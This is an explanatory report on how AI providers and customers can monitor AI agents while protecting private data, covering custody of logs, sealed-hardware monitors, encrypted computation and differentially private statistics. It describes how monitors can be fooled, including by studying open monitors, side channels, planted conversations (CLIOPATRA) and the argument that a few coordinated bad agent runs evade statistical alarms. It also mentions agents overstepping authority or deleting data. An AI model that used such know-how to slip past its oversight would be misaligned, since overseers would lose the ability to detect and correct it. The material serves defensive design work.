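The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on EFS. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the Center's president, Scott DePasquale, lists the questions that eight members wanted settled: who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

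| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content lies | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses this option | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds its own key | The customer, according to OpenAI's August preview |
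| What the monitor reads across sessions | Stored prompts and outputs | A rolling window of traffic | Interactions that a classifier or the sampling policy selected | Flagged content and a sample of requests |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic's approved reviewers may examine flags | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The same |
| When a provider's employee may look | Through a controlled route, for example after a flag | Never, if the customer chooses fully automated review | If the customer shares the content | If the law requires it |
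| Exceptions | Anthropic keeps flagged data, and data the law requires, for longer | Each protection is optional, so the customer has to select it | Images flagged as possible child abuse; functions that do not qualify | The same kinds of exception |

EFS offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options. A clinic that wants the strongest protection EFS offers has to select all three.

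### The case for letting the provider keep the content

A provider that can read a flagged conversation can find out what happened. Suppose the clinic hires a security firm to test its network using the clinic's agent. The monitor reports high-severity offensive cyber activity. The provider cannot tell from the category alone whether this is a test or an attack by somebody who has stolen the clinic's key. A reviewer who reads the conversation might find the terms of the test in the first prompt and close the case in a few minutes.

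The provider also learns from the reviewer's verdicts how often its monitor is wrong. Under customer custody, the provider depends on customers to report false alarms, and some will not do so. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not use conversations stored under EFS to train its classifiers, so discovering a mistake at one hospital would not automatically improve the monitor at another.

Attacks that involve several customers are harder still to investigate. If a thief used keys stolen from ten companies, each company could read only its own part of the attack. The provider's software might connect the parts, but it could not show one company another's conversations. Nobody could read the whole attack unless all ten companies agreed to share their conversations, whereas a provider that holds the content could investigate it like any other attack.

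Gogia, quoted by CBINEWS, said that in August Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

### The case for letting customers keep it

A provider that keeps every customer's conversations has a single store that is extremely attractive to thieves. Suppose it has 1,000 customers with three million traces each, like the hospital group, for a total of three billion. If any store has a 1% chance of being robbed in a given year, there is a 1% chance that thieves take all three billion traces from a central store. If each customer keeps its own traces instead, thieves will take three million from each of about ten customers that year.

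The expected loss is 30 million traces a year in both cases. So customer custody makes a catastrophic theft much less likely, but it reduces the average loss only if customers protect their stores better than the provider would. A large bank might well do so, but a small clinic probably wouldn't, although it may already have to protect patients' charts in the same cloud account.

The calculation also treats the 1,000 stores as independent, which makes customer custody look safer than it is. The provider's monitor has permission to read all of them, so an intruder who took control of it might copy conversations from many customers at once, much as the LiteLLM attackers collected many keys from a single gateway. Customers who control their storage still have some defence, because they can check their access logs for unusual reading and withdraw the monitor's permission.

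Regardless of who has the better security, the provider cannot reuse content it doesn't hold, and a court cannot make the provider hand it over. A court could still order the clinic to produce the content, but the clinic would at least know about the order and could object.

In exchange, the clinic takes on work. Convective points out that the clinic now holds up to 30 days of encrypted conversations, which its own access rules and retention policy have to cover. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the clinic's cloud company charges for storing and reading the data.

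### What if the customer is the one misusing the model?

Alerting the customer works well if the culprit is a clerk, a thief with a stolen key or an agent that has exceeded its authority. The clinic wants to stop all of these, and it knows better than the provider what its staff should be doing.

The alert is less useful if the company itself is using the model to attack others, because it then goes to the suspect, who can switch to a different method. A culprit on the clinic's security team would have the same advantage. Customers also control the storage, so they might delete incriminating records, although OpenAI's index could show that a record was missing.

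OpenAI has partly addressed this. It receives the category and severity, so it can act even if the customer does nothing. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests to GPT-5, an older model, first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

Under a separate arrangement, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep conversations that its classifiers have flagged, and people at the company may read them. OpenAI can impose this on a particular customer if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. This is a sensible compromise because it exposes the content of a few suspected customers instead of everybody's. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a customer who is misusing the model time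 to stop or move to another provider.

In its EFS announcement, Anthropic says the flags go directly to the customer and does not mention a parallel signal to itself. For customers on the interim ZDR offer, Anthropic still applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and may withdraw the offer in response to misuse. Both companies also decide which customers are eligible, which should keep out a criminal group that has just opened an account, but not one that has stolen a hospital's account.

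### Appealing against a category

Suppose OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert about the clinic's network test, and restricts the clinic's access. The clinic has the full alert and can find the conversation, so it knows that the security firm had permission.

OpenAI says customers can choose to share relevant information. But the clinic is not entirely free to refuse if it would otherwise lose the agent that handles its insurance correspondence. Sharing the conversation may also be unlawful if it contains patients' data. The clinic could send a redacted version, but OpenAI would have to trust that the clinic had not removed evidence against itself. A copy of the contract with the security firm might be enough to explain the network test, but a harmless conversation about a dangerous infection would be much harder to explain without showing what the doctor had asked.

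Limiting the damage from false alarms is therefore important. OpenAI recommends that organisations use safety identifiers, which allow it to block one end user instead of the whole organisation. In this case, it could block the security firm's tester without stopping the clinic's other agents. A waiting period like the one for GPT-5 also gives an innocent customer time to investigate, but a guilty customer can continue the misuse during that period.

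The clinic also needs someone who can investigate. In CBINEWS, Gogia argues that ZDR moves forensic work to the customer, and that PSP is not meant to be a company's forensic record. PSP stores only the interactions it selects, so the clinic may need its own logs to find out what happened before and after them. Anthropic developed EFS with companies whose reviewers were already trained and cleared for sensitive material, but a clinic with four doctors and a receptionist has no such team.

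### The monitor still reads the text

Even when content stays in the customer's storage, the provider's monitor has to decrypt each record to assess it, unless it uses special cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise that their employees cannot see the content, but an engineer who could change the monitor might make it copy conversations elsewhere or include a quotation in an alert. The promise therefore depends on how well the provider controls its own software.

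That control is very hard for outsiders to check. When OpenAI previewed PSP, The Next Web noted that nobody outside OpenAI could yet verify its central claim, that the system finds patterns across interactions without anyone at OpenAI reading them. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and verification the hard part.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, has proposed technical guarantees that customers could check. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses encryption and isolated hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates as unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because customers have to check each new version of the monitor.

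The added risk is limited because the model has to read Maria's chart to draft the reply, and a dishonest provider could copy the chart at that moment with or without a monitor. Storage mainly affects how much an intruder can take. Somebody who broke into a provider for one day could copy that day's conversations if the provider kept nothing, but about a month's if it kept everything for 30 days. Under PSP, the intruder would get fewer of the older conversations, because the system stores only some of them, and would also need access to customers' storage.

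### People on consumer plans

None of these protections cover ordinary accounts. Axios reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic's June rule did not affect its Free, Pro and Max plans, because the company already kept conversations from them.

Besides money, another reason for the difference is that a hospital has employees who can investigate an alert about somebody else, while an alert about a person's private account would go straight to the suspect. But this explains only why customer custody suits businesses better. OpenAI's provider-stored version gives the company a category and a severity without letting its staff read the content, and it could in principle do the same for consumers. Appeals would be a problem, since far more people would have to decide whether to disclose a private conversation to get their account back.

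The protection of a patient's chart currently depends on which account someone else used to send it. If the hospital's agent sends the chart through an account with zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no copy. If a clerk pastes the same chart into a personal account, the provider may store it and its employees may be able to read it, probably without the patient ever knowing.

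## Can hardware or cryptography stop the monitor's operator from reading the data?

A clinic that relies on a provider's promise not to look at monitored content has to trust the provider's staff and internal controls. Several technologies could reduce the trust it needs, some by sealing the monitor off from the people who run it and others by letting a computer work on data it cannot read.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for comparing these technologies. Structured transparency means enforcing chosen rules about who learns what, when, and what they may do with it. One example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. A human inspector who opens the bag learns what is in it, so somebody then has to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues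 call this the recursive oversight problem. They split structured transparency into five parts.

| Part | At the clinic | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The provider runs the monitor without reading Maria Lopez's chart | Sealed hardware, computation on encrypted data |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out her diagnosis from an alert | Alerts of fixed form, statistical noise |
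| Input verification | The monitor receives a true record of what the agent did | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The verdict comes from the monitor that both sides agreed on | Proof from the hardware, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Flow governance | The provider cannot change the monitor's task alone | Control divided among several parties |

A clinic needs a combination of tools, because hiding the chart from the provider achieves little if the alert then describes it.

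### A monitor in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Both ordinary processors and the graphics chips that run language models can provide one. A clinic could use a TEE as follows.

1. The provider shows the monitor's program and model to the clinic, or to an auditor the clinic trusts, who examines them and computes their digest.
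2. The provider loads the monitor into the TEE. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the operator's software never has.
3. The clinic sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip computes a digest of the program it has loaded and signs the digest and the nonce with a secret key built into the hardware.
5. The clinic checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the digest matches the approved one, and that the nonce is its own. This check is called remote attestation.
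6. The clinic releases the key to its encrypted traces, in a form that only this TEE can use.
7. The monitor decrypts a trace inside the TEE, judges it, and sends out only a category and a severity.

The nonce prevents the provider from replaying an old signature after switching to another program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) extends the method to individual results with a system that signs digests of the input, the model and the output. The clinic could later use such a signature to prove that the approved monitor gave a particular verdict on a particular trace.

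OpenAI is testing this kind of protection for the model itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that on 25 November the company announced a pilot with a small group of business customers, whose prompts and responses it processes in attested hardware. This matters for monitoring too, because the agent's model reads the same chart.

### How much a sealed monitor slows down

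The hardware has to encrypt data moving between chips, which takes time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with this protection on and off. With protection on, the models lost about 1% to 3% of their speed when well configured, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Much of the avoidable loss came from a delay of about 12 microseconds on each of the many small commands that the main processor sends to the graphics chip. In a simulated step of text generation, the protected version took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one when the processor sent these commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it bundled them.

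*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found less favourable results on an older chip, where requests took about 21% longer with a smaller model and 27% to 30% longer with a larger one. Duddu and He cite this benchmark but put the overhead below 7%, which looks too low for the added waiting time.

A monitor reads a long trace and writes a very short verdict. Asad and Grunseid found this pattern slow when a model is spread over several chips, because the chips have to exchange a lot of encrypted data while they read. On a single chip, long inputs may help. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a model with eight billion parameters and found that the relative slowdown shrank as inputs and batches grew. A clinic would therefore do best with a monitor small enough for one chip. Even a 40% loss of speed would only mean buying about 17 machines instead of ten, so speed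 is no longer a strong reason to reject sealed hardware.

### What the clinic still has to trust

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved monitor secretly copied every chart to another server, it would still pass the checks. Somebody therefore has to read the code and confirm that the running program was built from it. Confirming this requires a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same program.

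The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reported in December 2025 that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their sealed AI services. The security company Trail of Bits rated this a high-severity problem in Meta's service, because changing a single instruction might add a backdoor. It also found that Meta's attestations had no nonce from the user, so an attacker who had extracted a key could have used it indefinitely. Meta has since fixed the second flaw.

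Publishing the monitor can make it easier to evade. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) says that full attestation is practical only with open models and open code, but that attackers can study an open model offline to find inputs that fool it. A provider that watches for hackers therefore has good reason to keep its monitor secret. An auditor could examine the secret monitor and publish only its digest, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

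According to the LessWrong essay, researchers broke the hardware protections of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel in 2025 through physical attacks, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against such attacks. This is a serious limitation here because the operator the clinic wants to keep out may own the building that houses the machines. A TEE protects much better against an engineer who has only remote access.

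The clinic could reduce the danger by having a cloud company host the machines while the AI provider supplies the monitor. The provider would then have no physical access to the machines, and the cloud company would have no control over the program. As another defence, Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of its circuit boards during manufacture, then scans a sample of machines again after deployment.

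Side-channel attacks infer secrets from effects such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access. For example, a monitor might write a longer chain of reasoning about suspicious traces than about harmless ones. The operator could then guess which traces it had flagged by timing it, without decrypting anything. Duddu and He make their model produce the same amount of text every time, which hides the length of the answer. They do not study attacks on the chip itself, and Asad and Grunseid did not test security.

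### Appeals, incidents and updates

The three problems that Tetali listed as unsolved all arise because a sealed monitor also excludes people who have good reasons to look inside.

In an appeal, a signed verdict can show whether the approved monitor judged the right trace, but not whether its judgement was correct. Someone has to read the trace to check that, and the provider might not trust the clinic's own reviewer.

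Protected mode makes faults harder to diagnose. Engineers normally examine the program's memory and timing, but Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools for this turn off in protected mode so that they cannot leak data. If the clinic's monitor stopped flagging wrong charts, engineers would have to reproduce the fault with invented patient data, and they might fail if the cause was something unusual in the real traces.

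An update changes the program's digest, so the clinic has to approve the new version before releasing its key. A careful review might take weeks, during which the old monitor would miss a newly discovered attack. Automatic approval is faster, but it would let through a malicious update like the ones attackers published for LiteLLM. The clinic could let a trusted auditor approve urgent fixes and have each approval expire after a few days unless the clinic confirmed it.

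### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Both are easiest to follow with a very small monitor. Suppose it scores each email as

score = 4 × patients named + 3 × attachments + 5 × new recipient

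where the last value is 1 if the clinic has never written to the address before, and 0 otherwise. The monitor flags any score of 12 or more. An email that names two patients, has one attachment and goes to a new address scores 8 + 3 + 5 = 16.

With homomorphic encryption, the clinic encrypts the values 2, 1 and 1 and sends them to the provider. The provider multiplies the encrypted values by 4, 3 and 5 and adds the results to get an encrypted 16, which only the clinic can decrypt. This suits a clinic that wants to use someone else's monitor to supervise its own agent, but it is much less useful to a provider that suspects the clinic of misuse, because the clinic receives the verdict and could lie about it.

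With multi-party computation, the clinic can split each value into two random-looking shares and send them to two servers. Adding the shares and keeping only the last two digits gives the true value, so 81 and 21 stand for 2. Each server calculates the score from its own shares.

| | Patients named | Attachments | New recipient | Score, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
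| Server A's shares | 81 | 37 | 58 | 25 |
| Server B's shares | 21 | 64 | 43 | 91 |

The two results add up to 116, or 16 after dropping the first digit. Neither server can learn anything about the email from its own shares, but together they could recover everything. The servers also have to exchange messages to check whether the score is at least 12 without revealing it. They can then give the verdict to whichever party the agreement names, including the provider. *CryptGPU* (2021) uses three servers and also splits the model into shares, so that no single server can read the email, the model or the result.

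A language model involves billions of such calculations, and many of its steps are harder than adding and multiplying. Duddu and He collected published speeds:

- with homomorphic encryption, BERT-base, a small model often used to classify text, took about 10 minutes to process 128 tokens on a graphics chip;
- with multi-party computation, LLaMA-7B, a much larger model that writes text, took five to eight minutes for each token.

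If the clinic feeds a 10,000-token trace to BERT-base in pieces of 128 tokens, the monitor would need about 13 hours to process it. At that rate, the hospital group would need about 55,000 graphics chips running continuously to handle its 100,000 runs a day. Models of LLaMA-7B's size took two or three seconds to answer a question about a document in Duddu and He's sealed hardware, so encrypted computation is still hundreds of times too slow for a monitor that reads whole traces. Encrypted computation is already practical for something like the three-number classifier, but software at the clinic then has to read the email and supply the numbers.

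### Proving that a projection is correct

A dishonest clinic could enter zeros. It could also falsify the projections in Oswal and Cadeddu's design, because its own software computes them.

The clinic could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a projection is correct. It would prove that it knows a complete set of email parameters whose digest matches the one in the log, and that the recipient's address in those parameters ends in "northway.example". The monitor would learn nothing else about the parameters.

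To produce the proof, the clinic's software translates the calculation into a large set of equations that can all hold only if the calculation is correct, then proves that it has values that satisfy them all. Text is awkward to handle this way. An ordinary program finds the domain in an email address by reading until it reaches the @ sign and taking what follows. The equations are fixed before anybody knows where the @ sign is, so they have to cover every possible position. For an address of up to 64 characters, a simple version would consider 64 starting points for each of up to 64 characters in the domain, or 4,096 combinations.

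The equations must also reproduce the formatting rules for the parameters, including field order and the treatment of quotation marks. The digest requires more equations because SHA-256 rearranges individual bits, and many proof systems, which calculate with very large numbers, need separate equations for each bit. This can take tens of thousands of equations for every 64 bytes of text.

This is probably manageable for the short parameters of one email, though far slower than an ordinary check. But the clinic could avoid most of the work by storing the name and the domain as separate fields, each with its own salted digest, as Fett and colleagues' standard for digital credentials would allow. It could then reveal the domain and its salt, and the monitor could check them with one ordinary digest calculation. The mail gateway would have to build the address from the same two fields. The clinic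 would need such a gateway even with a zero-knowledge proof, because the proof covers what the clinic logged, not what it sent.

Proving that a whole language model ran correctly is much harder. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that an earlier method, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove the result of a model run that took about 10 seconds. At that rate, the hospital group would need more than 900 machines to prove its monitor's verdicts. *TensorCommitments* cuts the time to about a tenth of a second but does not prove that the whole calculation was correct.

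### A language model as the trusted go-between

Many questions about an agent's work can't be answered with a few numbers. A regulator might want to know whether a clinic's agent has sent any patient's record to the wrong person, but the clinic is unwilling to hand over its traces. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as an intermediary. The two sides agree on the model, the exact question, the permitted inputs and the permitted answers. The model processes the private data in an isolated environment, outputs only "yes" or "no", and retains none of the data.

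*LLM-Secured Systems* (Gooen, 2024) describes a more flexible version, in which a model holds all of a person's files and decides what to tell each person who asks, much as a private lawyer would. It might confirm that somebody was in Hawaii on a certain date without handing over their photographs. Gooen suggests strictly limiting how much text the model may release each day and logging every question and answer. The model could also work behind an existing permission system, where it could refuse access but never grant more.

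Thirteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of the clinic's 5,000 patients, so the regulator and the clinic should fix the questions in advance and limit how often the regulator can ask them.

A freer model can also be tricked. Duddu and He built such an intermediary from three small open models running in sealed hardware. One party supplied a private document, and others asked questions about it. The hardware worked correctly, but when the researchers asked questions designed to extract private details, two of the models revealed some in their answers every time, and the third did so 59% of the time.

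They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked every answer and rewrote any that leaked. This reduced the success rate of these attacks to 1–3%. Attacks that asked for indirect descriptions or spellings of the private details still succeeded 2–5% of the time. Checking an answer took almost nine seconds, and rewriting one took another 29. The true leakage may be higher, because the team counted only details that Presidio had recognised as sensitive, and Presidio missed many personal details in Zheng and colleagues' tests. A monitor that can send only a category and a severity avoids most of this leakage.

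Searching a large store of traces can also leak information. If the model opens only the relevant records, the operator can see which ones they are, even if their contents are encrypted. In Duddu and He's tests, an observer could pick out a relevant record 63% of the time. They reduced this to 5% by having the model read the entire database for every batch of questions. They consider this impractical for more than 100,000 records, and the hospital group stores three million traces.

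The answers may also be wrong. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to check whether the points of a network were coloured so that no two connected points matched, it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far better, but, as they point out, confidence in a model rests on tests, whereas cryptographic methods come with mathematical proofs of what they guarantee. The researchers suggest combining the two, for instance by having the model write a program for the parts of a task that have exact rules.

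### Who decides what the monitor looks for?

If a hospital's managers added the category "criticises management" to a sealed monitor that reads their staff's conversations with an agent, the managers would receive a list of critics, even though the TEE would still protect the conversations from the operator as well as before and the attestation would still be valid. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" for this reason. Their example is a company that analyses people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and then uses the results to manipulate those people.

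Better privacy technology may lead to more monitoring. Gooen expects surveillance to increase substantially as it becomes cheaper and more acceptable, and warns that authoritarian leaders could impose it on others while exempting themselves. Another concern, raised in the LessWrong essay, is that a provider allowed to see messages meeting certain criteria could later widen those criteria.

Attestation can at least make such a change visible. If the list of categories is part of the approved program, adding a category changes the program's digest, and whoever holds the key to the traces can refuse to release the key. In the hospital, though, the managers would hold it. Trask and colleagues suggest sharing control with outside groups, so the hospital could divide the key between its managers and representatives of staff and patients. The representatives would still have to decide whether the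 harm covered by a proposed category was serious enough to justify having software read every trace.

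## Can overseers work from statistics instead of individual records?

Overseers could also do without individual traces. Software would read every run and give overseers only totals and patterns, such as how often agents email insurers and what kinds of mistakes they make. AI companies already use this method to study how people use their chatbots.

### Clio and its successor

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, the system works in five steps:

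1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that might identify a person or a small organisation.

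The team tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations covering 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, which matter more to an overseer, it assigned 84% correctly.

To measure leakage, the team had a model rate 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The last result depends on how accurately the model detected private information.

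Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research teams each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked every group first. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the Imperial team identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

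### Extracting a diagnosis from a group description

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. They added an invented patient's conversation to 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to be grouped with the patient's and to make the model include the diagnosis in its description of the group.

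When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of 100 patients. With other models, it was right for up to 81%. Guessing from the known facts alone was right for 22%.

The attack weakens as the number of conversations grows. In a stricter version, the attacker knew five symptoms but named a disease only if a description revealed it. With Claude models, this worked for 26% of patients when there were 1,000 conversations and 2% when there were 100,000, but every disease the attacker named was correct.

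The automated privacy check flagged none of 163 descriptions that had revealed a patient's disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. This casts doubt on Clio's own finding of no leakage, which came from a similar check.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The attacker would not know when a study was collecting conversations, and the planted ones would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's details in advance, and that the Imperial College audit did not test planted conversations. (Kairouz, who works at Google, also helped to develop a rival system, Urania.)

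Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a service with a huge number of users, but much weaker for a clinic. An agent that sends insurers 40 emails each working day sends fewer than 1,000 a month, and anybody can plant text by writing to the clinic.

Exact counts can also reveal facts about individuals without any planted text. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if the system hides the "high" category because it is too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation.

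### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that the published result depends very little on any one record. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by a single record, and let *M* be the program that produces the statistics. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

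Suppose *D* includes Maria Lopez's run and *D*′ doesn't. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, any result is at most e (about 2.72) times as likely with the run as without it, and vice versa. An insurer who thought there was a 10% chance that the data included Maria's run could be at most 23% sure after reading the statistics. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ allows a small exception to this limit, and researchers often set it to about one in 100,000. "Pure" differential privacy means that δ is 0.

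For a simple count, the program can draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve. When ε is 1, the noise changes the count by about one on average. A hospital whose monitor flagged 1,009 runs might publish 1,008 or 1,011, which would be just as useful.

### What the guarantee costs

Descriptions of conversations are much harder to protect than counts. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's system, which uses differential privacy to do the same task as Clio. Clio relies on models following an instruction to leave out private details, but Urania's guarantee holds even if the models don't follow it.

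Urania groups the conversations using a method with built-in noise, then adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description using only the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

The researchers compared the results with those of a simplified Clio.

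| Setting | Total ε | Groups | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least private | 17 | about 3,700 | 72% |
| Most private | 5 | about 300 | 8% |

Models acting as judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An overseer looking for a particular failure could easily miss it under a label that broad.

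Even the most private setting allows a result to be up to e⁵ (about 148) times as likely with a given conversation as without it. Weak guarantees can still help in practice. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε at 25, which guarantees almost nothing. The share of named diseases that were correct fell from 100% on Clio to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. With ε at 50, the share was between 58% and 100%.

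Overseers can get better answers if they choose their questions in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out which categories the questions require and releases an artificial table with similar statistics to the real data. With ε at 1, a model using this table answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% using Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP because Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation. That would be a serious weakness in monitoring agents, where the failure may be a sequence of actions, such as opening a chart, emailing it and deleting the log.

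The noise added to protect privacy distorts results less when there is more data, because it stays the same size while the counts grow. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited pictures with Google's Gemini. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, without anyone looking at the prompts or images. A clinic has far too few runs to get such detailed statistics with so small an ε.

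Differential privacy also protects only what the system publishes. Software still has to read every conversation, so the operator could see the text unless another safeguard prevented it. Chen and colleagues cite another Google system that, for this reason, combines differential privacy with trusted execution environments.

### Why a single bad run stays hidden

Suppose a hospital publishes daily statistics that protect each run with pure differential privacy at ε = 1. An alarm goes off if the statistics look suspicious. On a day without bad runs, it has a 0.001 chance of going off. Differential privacy limits how much a single bad run can raise that chance.

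1. The alarm uses only the published statistics, so "the alarm goes off" corresponds to a set of possible results. The formula therefore applies to it, however clever the alarm is.
2. Adding one bad run multiplies the probability by at most e. The alarm now has a chance of at most 0.001 × 2.72, or about 0.0027.
3. For five coordinated bad runs, one can add them to the data one at a time. Each multiplies the limit by e again, which gives 0.001 × e⁵, or about 0.15.
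4. For seven, the limit is 0.001 × e⁷, or about 1.1. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit no longer constrains the alarm.

In general, the limit for *k* bad runs is 0.001 × e^(*k*ε), though a real alarm may do worse. For example, suppose the hospital counts emails to forbidden addresses, adds Laplace noise and raises the alarm if the result exceeds 6.2. If harmless runs never add to the count, the alarm performs as follows.

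| Bad runs that day | Highest possible chance of an alarm | Chance with this counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 7 | No useful limit | 0.77 |
| 10 | No useful limit | 0.99 |

The alarm would almost certainly miss one bad run but catch ten. However, few failures are as easy to count as emails to forbidden addresses. The hospital group's monitor in the earlier example flags about 1,000 harmless runs a day, and that number typically varies by about 31 in either direction by chance. Nine more flags from real misbehaviour would not stand out from this variation, even if the hospital group added no noise.

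The hospital could raise ε until one bad run became visible, but this would also weaken the protection of every other run. The formula treats a run where an agent leaks a chart the same as one where it correctly answers a question about Maria's knee. Any statistics that reliably reveal the leak could also reveal the question about Maria's knee.

Protecting each run separately also doesn't fully protect a patient who appears in several. If Maria appears in five runs, the factor for all five together is 148 instead of 2.72. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in Urania, which protects single conversations but not a user's whole history. The hospital could treat all of a patient's runs as one record, but that would require more noise, and repeated failures involving the same patient would be as hard to detect as a single failure.

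### What overseers can learn from the totals

Statistics are useful for revealing problems that nobody thought to look for. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them.

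To act on such findings, however, Anthropic needed individual records. Clio's best-known safety success came from a version with weaker privacy protection. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Clio's safety investigations omit the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and that staff can link the results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results, and designated reviewers may then read flagged conversations.

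Overseers can also use statistics to find a monitor's systematic mistakes. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' flags with a second model's judgement of how worrying each group of conversations was. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They also flagged only 31% of conversations in a group involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

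The hospital group could do the same with its 1,000 daily false alarms. If a report showed that about 300 came from doctors properly sending charts to outside specialists, the hospital could add those specialists to its list of approved recipients. Reviewers would then open about 300 fewer harmless traces a day, and noise that changed the count by one or two would make no difference. Before updating the list, someone would still have to check a few of the traces, because the model that sorted them might have misclassified real leaks as proper referrals.

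The wording of the questions can skew the results. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial, which exaggerates how often things go wrong. It recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable". Badly worded questions are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, but Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. A hospital that tested its questions on invented patients could also get misleading results on real ones.

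Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If one of the hospital group's agents deleted the patient database, that run would be one of three million that month, and overseers would see the statistics only after the deletion. To prevent it, a monitor would have to check the command before the agent carried it out.

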